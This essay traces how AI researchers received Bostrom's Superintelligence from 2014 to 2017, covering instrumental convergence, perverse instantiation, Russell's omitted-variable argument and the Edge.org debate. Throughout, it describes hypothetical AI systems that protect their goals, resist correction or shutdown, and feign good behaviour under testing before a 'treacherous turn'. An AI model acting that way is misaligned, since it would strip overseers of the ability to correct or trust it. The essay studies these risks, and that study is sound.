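# How AI researchers received Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014 to 2017

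## What the book argued about goals, and the field that received it

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what might follow if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, argued that such a machine could destroy humanity without any malice, by pursuing a goal that its makers had specified badly. Preventing this meant solving what he called the control problem, which is how to ensure that a machine more capable than its makers does what they want. The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, as Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* AI researchers, meaning people who publish technical work on AI or machine learning, were then having a run of success after decades in which their field had twice lost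 its funding and its reputation.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. An earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields. The definition excludes IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It also excludes the scientific community, which has done what no single person could but is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do most human work about as well as a typical person. Bostrom expected the gap between HLMI and superintelligence to be small, and compared progress to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station".

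Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent seeks for its own sake. If so, a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily see for itself which goals are worth having. The thesis depends on defining "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A good planner can look for the best way to count the grains of sand on a beach just as well as it can look for a cure for a disease. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will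 do. The same reply applies to the objection that a fully rational agent would grasp moral truths and act on them, since a system might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty that requires.

Bostrom allowed for some exceptions to the thesis, since a very stupid system might not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that could rewrite itself and wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He put a bigger limit in a footnote. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it does not follow that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they chose. The thesis alone is therefore no basis for predicting what the machines people build will be like. In the book, Bostrom added a second claim. He wrote that it is technically a lot easier to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi than one that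 values human welfare, so without a special effort the first superintelligence may well end up with some such simple goal. AI researchers were better placed than a philosopher to dispute this claim because it was about engineering.

Bostrom argued that even a machine built to calculate pi could be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones. He developed the idea from two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had written of "basic AI drives". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he gave the example of filing a tax return, which most people have reasons to do but nobody has a drive to do. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists to pursue it, so it has a reason to preserve itself whether or not its designers gave it any wish to survive.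 It is also more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps it, so it has a reason to resist attempts to change it. More resources, better technology and greater intelligence help with nearly any goal, so the agent has reason to seek those too.

This thesis also has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or discard part of a goal if storing it uses more resources than it is likely to be worth. Bostrom claimed only that the convergent reasons hold across a wide range of goals and situations. But people compete with the machine for resources and might try to switch it off, and he thought this was enough to make a harmless-looking goal dangerous in a sufficiently powerful system.

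### Satisfying the letter of a goal

Bostrom's best-known examples concern well-intentioned goals. They illustrate what he called perverse instantiation, in which a machine satisfies the letter of its goal in a way that defeats its makers' intention. If the goal were "Make us smile", a superintelligence could paralyse human facial muscles into permanent smiles. Ruling out one method would still leave the machine free to find others. If the designers forbade direct interference with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead asked it to make people happy, it could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains.

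Bostrom accepted that a superintelligent machine might know what its makers meant, but he argued that it would not therefore do what they meant. Its final goal is to make people happy, and nobody gave it the separate goal of following its programmers' intentions. Knowing those intentions would mainly help it keep the programmers reassured until they could no longer interfere. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a survey of the debate by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015), carefully drew the same distinction, which readers easily miss. The danger comes from a system pursuing a precise but flawed goal, not from a system misunderstanding its instructions. Computer scientists call the quantity that a system is built to maximize or minimize its objective function. If that function leaves out or distorts something the designers care about, they call it a misspecified goal.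 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later put his own version of the argument in these terms.

The paperclip example goes back to the 2003 paper, where Bostrom mentioned a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the book it became an AI that manages a factory and is told by its makers to maximise paperclip output. It converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom classed the surplus of paperclips as perverse instantiation, and the factories and machinery that consume everything else as infrastructure profusion, in which the harm comes from the means used to reach a goal.

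Giving the machine a more modest goal does not obviously help. If the goal is to make at least one million paperclips, then even after making them the machine can never be entirely certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors or memory might be at fault. It therefore assigns success a probability *p* slightly below 1. Making another batch would raise that probability to *p* + *ε*, where *ε* may be minute. If the goal does not penalise further effort, continuing has an expected value of *p* + *ε* and stopping has one of *p*, so a machine that maximises expected value continues. If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, the machine makes no more of them but can keep recounting the ones it has and building more computers to check its reasoning.

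Bostrom's argument was conditional. He granted that the result changes if the machine's goal includes a penalty for plans with very wide effects, or if its motivation system is of some special kind. He also considered a machine that stops searching once it finds a plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success, and objected that the first such plan it finds might be the one that takes over everything. That objection shows that the safeguard could fail, but not how often it would. Bostrom claimed that people find it much easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one, but he did not say that the problem had no solution.

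### Why a mistake might be permanent

Bostrom thought engineers would "only get one chance" with superintelligence, so they could not learn from failures as they normally do. An unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, an example of instrumental convergence. He called failures of this kind malignant and observed that at most one could ever occur.

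Testing beforehand would not settle the matter either. Suppose developers keep a new system in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. Systems with harmless goals and systems with harmful ones can both pursue their goals better once released, so both have reason to behave well, and the test cannot tell them apart if the system is clever enough to see what the test is for. Bostrom called the moment when a system with harmful goals stops cooperating the treacherous turn. It is hard to guard against because all the earlier evidence would suggest that more intelligence makes systems safer. Smarter cars would have had fewer accidents, and smarter drones would have killed fewer bystanders. A treacherous turn does not require a plan to deceive. A system told to make its sponsor happy might please him with useful work for years, until it became capable enough to think of implanting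 electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain.

All this assumes a machine that nobody can stop, and Bostrom's reason for expecting one was the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines improving machines. He treated the rate of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After a crossover point, the system itself supplies most of the effort, and its capabilities could grow very fast. One project might then get ahead of all the others and gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

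Sympathetic readers doubted this part of the book most. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an otherwise admiring review, collected several objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it and a single project could not plausibly race ahead of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds up its development. Bostrom did not exclude a slow takeoff. Hanson's objection weakens the argument about permanence more than the argument about goals. If Hanson is right, a badly specified goal would still cause harm, but other powerful systems and their owners would be around to contain it, so "one chance" would be too strong.

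Bostrom concluded that a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. By "default" he meant what happens if nobody solves the control problem first. He attached no date to this, and wrote in the preface that he was not arguing that the world was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence" or that anyone could predict one with precision. He thought it somewhat likely that superintelligence would arrive this century. The first chapter cites surveys of expert opinion, which became the subject of a dispute in 2016, but he argued for starting early because the control problem has to be solved before a superintelligence is built, and solving it could take a long time. He also warned in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and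 maintained only that the usual view, that one could safely ignore the subject for now, was worse.

### The field in 2014

Bostrom complained that the founders of AI had paid no attention to risk, even though they expected human-level machines soon. That seems fair for most of them, but some people within computing had given warnings. Alan Turing said in 1951 that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could still turn off its power (quoted in Wilks 2019). The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine playing a war game by rules that did not match a country's real wishes might win on points at the cost of national survival. I. J. Good, a statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would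 set off an intelligence explosion and be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Most researchers in 2014 had the field's earlier disappointments in mind. AI began with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, whose organisers hoped for significant advances within two months. Early programs proved theorems and solved algebra problems, but only small ones. Bostrom explains why with the example of a program that has five axioms and tries every possible sequence of them. It has 3,125 sequences to check for a five-line proof and about 8.9 × 10³⁴ for a fifty-line proof, too many for any computer. By the mid-1970s funders had noticed that the promises were not being met, and the first "AI winter" began, a period of shrinking budgets and general scepticism. Funding returned in the early 1980s, when Japan launched its Fifth-Generation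 project and companies built hundreds of expert systems, programs that drew simple inferences from hand-coded rules. Small expert systems were of little use, and large ones were too expensive to maintain. A second winter followed at the end of the decade, and academics began to avoid the label "AI".

Conitzer (2016), an AI researcher at Duke University, described the habits researchers had acquired from the AI winters in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*. They had struggled to make their subject a respectable science, partly because of their own careless early claims, and had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. Many in machine learning no longer wanted to be called AI researchers. They had also seen special-purpose tricks solve chess and other supposed tests of intelligence, and had concluded that the hard problems must lie elsewhere. That is a reason to doubt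 that superintelligence is close, but it has little bearing on what a superintelligence would do with a bad goal. Bostrom had tried to keep those two questions separate.

Meanwhile, deep learning had begun to cast doubt on the lesson about special-purpose tricks. The method trains neural networks, layered systems of simple units that learn from examples, and its core ideas date from the 1980s. Burden and colleagues (2023), in their history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, date the change to 2012, when better hardware let researchers build large networks. Related techniques then brought rapid progress in recognising images and speech and in playing Atari games. Conitzer admits that most researchers had written the approach off, so the field's own forecasts had just failed over quite a short period. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that had set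 out to build general-purpose AI and had developed the Atari system. In his book, Bostrom thanks two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among others, for discussions that helped clarify his thinking.

AI researchers had already considered radical forecasts once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, David McAllester and Andrew Ng, all of whom later spoke publicly about the risks of advanced AI. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss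 the dangers of recombinant DNA. They stressed that the two meetings were otherwise different, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in an interim report for the *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panel also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems to minimise unexpected outcomes, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged its likelihood. The report is a summary by two chairs and does not record how many members held each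 view. Its criticism was aimed mainly at the futurist Ray Kurzweil and stories about rebellious robots, and it does not discuss the possibility that a machine might do great damage by pursuing a badly specified goal. The report is therefore good evidence that leading researchers in 2009 found radical forecasts implausible, but it gives little indication of how they would have answered Bostrom.

Five years later, in slides entitled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Since then, he said, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Decades of work on planning and reasoning had assumed such input and could now be put to use. He also cited unprecedented commercial interest in the field. He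 saw no consensus on what to do about any of this.

### How the book became famous

Few academic books on AI have had as much publicity. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended it (Musk also appears in Bostrom's acknowledgements), and Wilks counts Stephen Hawking among those who applauded it. All three warned publicly about superintelligent AI, and the warning became news because of who they were, though none was an AI researcher. Newspapers and magazines used the paperclip example as a short version of the argument. Chen's article opens with a superintelligence that ends the world because it "just wants more paper clips". Brundage complained in 2015 that the press was full of mischaracterisations, and that opinion pieces claimed to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do, which Bostrom had never denied. Many researchers therefore first encountered the argument in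 headlines, often as a prediction that hostile machines were coming. Conitzer wrote that he and his colleagues were "a bit frustrated" to find a picture from *The Terminator* on every other news article about their work.

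## Stuart Russell's version of the argument

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, was unusually well placed to put Bostrom's warning to AI researchers because he had written the field's leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. The first edition, from late 1994, treats search, planning and game playing as different ways of building rational agents, systems that choose the actions most likely to achieve their objectives. Russell later used the same vocabulary to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he recalled that in 1994 he already saw a problem in controlling systems smarter than their makers, but did not have a good understanding of why control would fail; he had an explanation by the end of 2014.

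### The article with Hawking

Russell had warned the general public about AI before Bostrom's book appeared, in *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), an article prompted by the release of the film *Transcendence* and published in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May. Russell was the only AI researcher among the four authors, who also included the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines that kept improving their own design might outsmart financial markets or develop weapons that people could not even understand. They said that if an alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, people would presumably do more than promise to leave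 the lights on, yet hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes, including Bostrom's, was doing serious research on AI's risks.

The article says that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all", but it does not explain why a very capable machine would do harm. A sceptical colleague could have answered that engineers generally do control what they build. Russell gave the missing explanation in November.

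### Two premises

On 14 November 2014, Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays, published an essay on "the myth of AI" by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The editor, John Brockman, invited replies and mentioned Bostrom's book as one reason the subject had come up again. Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", appeared later than most of the others. He thought many contributors were answering bad arguments, such as blunt extrapolations from Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) or stories about machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring the better arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom.

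The main concern, Russell wrote, is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision has high expected utility, as measured by a utility function that gives each outcome a number. A human designer presumably specifies this function. Russell's first premise is that the function may not match human values perfectly, because those values are at best very hard to pin down. His second premise, which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence in other words, is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computational resources.

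Russell's reply left out much of Bostrom's case, including the intelligence explosion and the single project that gets ahead of the world, so a reader who shared Hanson's doubts about those could still accept it. As a result, its conclusion is weaker. Russell claimed that a highly capable decision maker "can have an irreversible impact on humanity", especially one with access through the internet to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. He did not argue that it would, or that there would be only one chance to get it right.

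Russell also argued that the danger came from ordinary research, since mainstream AI had always aimed at better decisions, whatever the utility function, and the field was spending billions a year on that goal. Bostrom's institute, FHI, reposted the core of Russell's reply as a description of its own position, and a later survey of AI researchers included a question based on it. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* summarizes the argument as saying that advanced AI will be able to make high-quality decisions but may not share human values perfectly.

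### The variables left out of the objective

Russell gave his colleagues a technical reason to expect trouble from a small mismatch between a system's objective and what people care about. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

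For example, a computer divides 100 units of water between a factory, which gets *x*, and a town, which gets *y*. Its designers told it to maximise 3*x*, the value of the factory's output. They also care about the town, so the true value of a division is 3*x* + 40√*y*. The square root means that the first few units matter a great deal to the town and later ones matter less.

| Water for the town (*y*) | Water for the factory (*x*) | Objective (3*x*) | True value (3*x* + 40√*y*) |
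|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 44 | 56 | 168 | 433 |
| 11 | 89 | 267 | 400 |
| 1 | 99 | 297 | 337 |
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 300 |

The computer sets *y* to 0. This scores 300 on its objective, the highest possible, and the true value is also 300. The best division gives the town about 44 units and is worth about 433. Moving one more unit to the town reduces output by 3 and adds 20/√*y* in value to the town, and the two are equal when √*y* is 20/3. Even switching the factory off and giving the town everything would be worth 400. Taking the town's last unit is the most wasteful step, because it adds 3 to the computer's objective and destroys 40 of value to the town.

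The computer takes the town's water because water is scarce, the objective assigns no value to the town's share, and every unit taken raises the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper from Russell's university, proved a general version of this. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, a shared constraint limits how much of everything there can be, and a machine's objective includes only some of the attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled there.

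The true value can rise for a long time before it falls. If the town starts with all the water, the value rises from 400 to 433 as the computer diverts the first 56 units to the factory. It then falls, but the division isn't worse than it was at the start until the town is down to about 11 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an example of a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the objective contains only the first two. Total value rose at first, levelled off and then dropped quickly. Early success is therefore weak evidence that an objective is good enough to leave running.

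Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. The comparison is close because the same matter cannot be both bread and gold, so more of one means less of the other. The same scarcity explains a scenario described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. Objecting to a proposal to train machines to make people smile, he had predicted that a powerful machine would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. His *Edge instantiation* (2016) cites Russell's observation and explains that the faces would be tiny because the objective depends only on their number, and smaller faces leave room for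 more.

### When the claim fails

The factory example shows why Russell needed the word "often". If the town draws its water from a spring that the factory cannot use, the computer gains nothing by changing *y*. If the factory can process only 60 units, the computer leaves 40 for the town, and the true value is 433, almost exactly the best possible. If the factory's workers live in the town and need 20 units to survive, the computer leaves them 20, for a true value of about 419, but this protection disappears once the computer can replace the workers.

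The omitted variable also has to matter. If the designers valued the town's water at 3√*y* instead of 40√*y*, the computer's choice would lose them less than 1 out of about 301. Even in the original example, the loss is limited because the town cannot have less than no water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimisation makes people arbitrarily worse off only if two conditions hold. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh everything gained elsewhere. No theorem can settle whether the real world meets those conditions.

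Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, found a different gap in the argument. He argued that Russell's claim is plausible when a machine pushes a variable to a value that would never occur naturally, but less obvious when an ordinary value will do. He imagined a machine that can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. If its goal is to make as many as possible, it would take over the world, but it could meet a goal of 15 by using efficient methods.

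Armstrong then weakened his own objection. Suppose the machine loses points according to the square of its distance from 15 widgets. If *v* is the number it makes, its expected score is:

expected score = −(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)²

Efficient production takes care of the second term. But output will still vary because the world is unpredictable, so the machine can raise its score by reducing the variance. The ideal variance is zero, which is a very unusual value. To get closer to it, the machine might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and finally remove anyone who could interfere. The formula describes the same behavior as Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its paperclips. How far a real system would go depends on how much variation it could remove by cheap and harmless means. A warehouse might remove nearly all of it, but the formula includes no penalty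 for pursuing the rest.

The designers of the water system could simply add the town to the objective if there were only one town to consider. But Russell's first premise is that the full list of what people care about is too long and too vague for anyone to write down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to measure how hard the task is. They considered objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the machine reached them, and counted the bits of information about people's true preferences that such an objective would have to contain. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable machine that pursues almost any fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large number of bits.

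Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe in a way that shows the role of competence. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two. They also proved that limiting a machine's capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes, as in the example of the factory that can process only 60 units. They conceded to the sceptics that most known cases of machines exploiting flaws in their objectives have been benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective afterwards.

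### Changing the objective afterwards

The argument depends on whether designers can keep fixing the objective, and Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who contributed to the Edge exchange, assumed they could. In his reply, which also appears on his blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, he called the matter an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, they would change its algorithms. He thought AI was improving steadily rather than exponentially, which left decades for corrections. He could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable.

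Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results partly support Kelly. If people revise the objective at regular intervals, the machine can keep making them better off, provided that it does not waste resources or change the world faster than they can react. Another remedy is to forbid the machine to change anything its objective omits. In the water example, if the town's share stays at 40, every gain in output is a real gain. But the designers must then either know what to protect or find a way to limit the machine's effects on everything at once, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had a workable formula for limiting all effects.

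Correction also requires a machine that lets people correct it. Instrumental convergence puts this in doubt, because it gives a machine reason to protect its present goal. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) made essentially this reply to Kelly, taking it from Bostrom's book. The reply holds for a capable agent with a fixed objective and some understanding of its situation. It did not apply to the software of 2014, which Kelly was mostly describing and for which his remedy was the right one.

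### Rutherford and Szilard

"Of Myths and Moonshine" takes its title from an episode in nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading expert on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of a neutron-driven chain reaction. In March 1939 he demonstrated fission in uranium, and he later wrote that he went home that night with very little doubt that the world was "headed for grief".

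Russell aimed the story at the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on Robohub three days before Lanier's essay, Brooks had written that building an AI capable of real malevolence would most likely take thousands of scientists and engineers "centuries". Russell replied that a breakthrough may refute an authoritative denial within hours.

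The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is possible in his own field, right up to the day before, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A fair count would have to include the experts who were right to be sceptical and those who were wrongly confident, like the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop. The "hours" also measure the time from Rutherford's denial to Szilard's idea. The demonstration took another five and a half years, which is a more useful number for judging how much warning there might be.

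Russell accepted much of this. He wrote in the reply that none of it proved AI would end the world, and that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough. That low bar justifies some research, but it gives little guidance on how much, or on what else people should give up to reduce the risk. In 2017 he limited the analogy further. He did not think AI could go from "never" to reality as suddenly as nuclear physics had, because he believed it needed more than one breakthrough. He worried that even five or six years' notice would be too short to solve the control problem.

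### The other replies

Edge lists eighteen respondents to Lanier, most of them from outside AI research, and their replies are better evidence of how the warning had reached educated people than of whether it was correct. The physicist Lee Smolin thought that those who feared AI offered only a prediction based on Moore's law. MIRI answered that neither it nor Bostrom argued that way. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "a parochial alpha-male psychology" in the fear that intelligent machines would want to take over, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom agreed with that distinction, which is close to his orthogonality thesis. Pinker's reply leaves out instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a desire to dominate anyone. Pamela McCorduck sided with Bostrom and expected a slow inquiry involving ethicists and lawyers as well as computer scientists.

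Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had made the more original argument that the harm comes from believing AI is a new kind of creature, partly because this belief hides the unpaid work of the people whose data makes the software run. Automatic translation, for example, depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators. Lanier also asked readers to imagine a swarm of cheap killer drones. He argued that it makes no difference to the victims whether teenagers or an algorithm sent the drones, so society should worry about the actuators, the devices that act on the physical world.

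Lanier's advice is sensible for drones but less convincing as a reply to Russell, whose machine could use actuators that already exist, such as screens and infrastructure on the internet. Controls on weapons would not address the danger from a system that can plan well enough to use ordinary equipment for unexpected purposes. But Lanier and most of the others wrote before Russell replied, so the Edge exchange contains little or no criticism of the version of the argument that AI researchers would have found hardest to dismiss.

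### Russell's later position

In 2014 Russell wrote that the field should change its goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem. He considered regulating basic research infeasible and misdirected, and said nobody in the field was calling for it. He expected alignment to become a normal part of AI, as containment is of nuclear fusion research, and noted that even fairly unintelligent machines would need it if they worked among people. The word "provably" is in tension with his first premise, that human values are very hard to pin down, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove. His technical papers of the next few years addressed that difficulty.

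Russell defended the argument against Oren Etzioni in 2016, and by 2017 he sounded more impatient with his colleagues. He said he kept asking himself whether he had made a mistake, but that none of the arguments for ignoring the problem "hold water", and that they seemed more like defensive reactions than serious thought. He now discussed the alternative to solving the control problem, which was to slow AI down or prevent some kinds of system altogether. He thought this would be extremely difficult because intelligent systems are worth so much money. He also worried that governments tend to regulate badly because they act after a catastrophe, when people are outraged and afraid.

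Russell set out his views at length in *Human Compatible* (2019). The reviewer in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. Russell had closed "Of Myths and Moonshine" by saying that the world need not be headed for grief. In June 2026, the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* ("AI expert Russell warns of the extinction of humanity") quoted him as saying that humanity was losing control of the technology.

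## Researchers who publicly took the risk seriously

Several other established AI researchers said publicly between 2014 and 2017 that superintelligence deserved attention, but their claims differed. Some thought that superintelligence was possible, some that badly specified goals would make it dangerous, some that the danger was large, and some only that research should start now. A researcher could consistently want research now while thinking the danger small, as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft roughly did.

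Few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly", according to *The AI Wars* (2015) by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, mentions the growing popularity of Bostrom's book among that year's events. It was campaigning for the change it described, so it is not a neutral source. Some of the strongest statements also predate the book.

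### Views older than the book

Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, took the risk seriously before *Superintelligence* was published, and Bostrom developed the idea of instrumental convergence from Omohundro's 2008 papers. In January 2015, Omohundro restated the argument in one of nearly 200 short essays on machines that think published by the website Edge.org. He warned that systems are likely to protect themselves and gather resources in harmful ways unless their designers carefully build in human ethical values. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reprints part of his essay.

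Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and concluded that such a machine would come close to having absolute power. In a 2011 interview with the website Less Wrong, which NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* later picked out for its candour, he gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. He ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said that if this meant within a year or so of human-level AI, the chance was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate. Even 5 per cent is far more than the "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" Russell later asked people to accept. Legg also doubted how much anyone could do yet. Researchers did not agree on how a human-level AI would work, so he thought an abstract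 analysis of how to make one safe would be "very shaky".

David McAllester, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on long-term control at AAAI's Asilomar meeting in 2009, but evidently did not share the meeting's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of concerned researchers published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted an account of a conversation in which McAllester said machines would definitely outthink people eventually, and might do so within a couple of decades.

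On his own blog, McAllester was more cautious about dates. He recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used to say human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. McAllester thought this uncertainty made it prudent to consider how to make AI friendly. He also expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide "an excellent test bed" for doing so. Bostrom's treacherous turn directly challenges that plan, because experiments on early systems could reveal many ordinary faults but could not rule out a treacherous turn.

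Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, published *The Technological Singularity* in August 2015, a year after Bostrom's book. In Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*, he said that when he began writing it a couple of years earlier, few people even within AI knew the basic arguments. He thought human-level AI might arrive this century. Even if it was decades away, he thought its consequences could be so great that people needed to start talking about them now.

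### Goals that go wrong

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, engaged with Bostrom's argument in more technical detail than most. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites the book on perverse instantiation and explains why he expected the safeguards used in existing software to stop working. Engineers largely designed a self-driving car's model of roads, signs and pedestrians, so they can specify its cautious responses one by one. Hibbard then imagined a company that supplies everyone with a talking electronic companion, and whose central AI learns from these devices how billions of people influence one another. Engineers could not list the safeguards that model needs because they could not understand it. If the chief executive told the AI to maximise profits, it would obey the law only where breaking it would cost money.

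Hibbard thought that people could never describe their values adequately in rules, and that machines should learn them statistically instead. But a machine that learns to satisfy people might do so by changing them. For example, it might have a choice between leaving people as they are, with a satisfaction of 6 out of 10, and putting electrodes in their brains, after which they would report 10. If it scores each future by the ratings of the people in it, it chooses the electrodes. Hibbard proposed having the machine evaluate outcomes at one time from the point of view of people at another. If people today would give the electrodes a 0 and the ordinary future a 6, the machine doesn't use the electrodes. This protects people from manipulation, but it could also tie the machine to one generation's opinions, and Hibbard also discussed how its values might change as humanity's do. The method also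 works only if the machine has learned today's values accurately.

Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI system ethical, and proposed estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. This is a more modest aim than Russell's "provably aligned", and easier to reconcile with the vagueness of human values. Hibbard listed MIRI as one of his two affiliations, so his support is weak evidence of opinion in the wider field.

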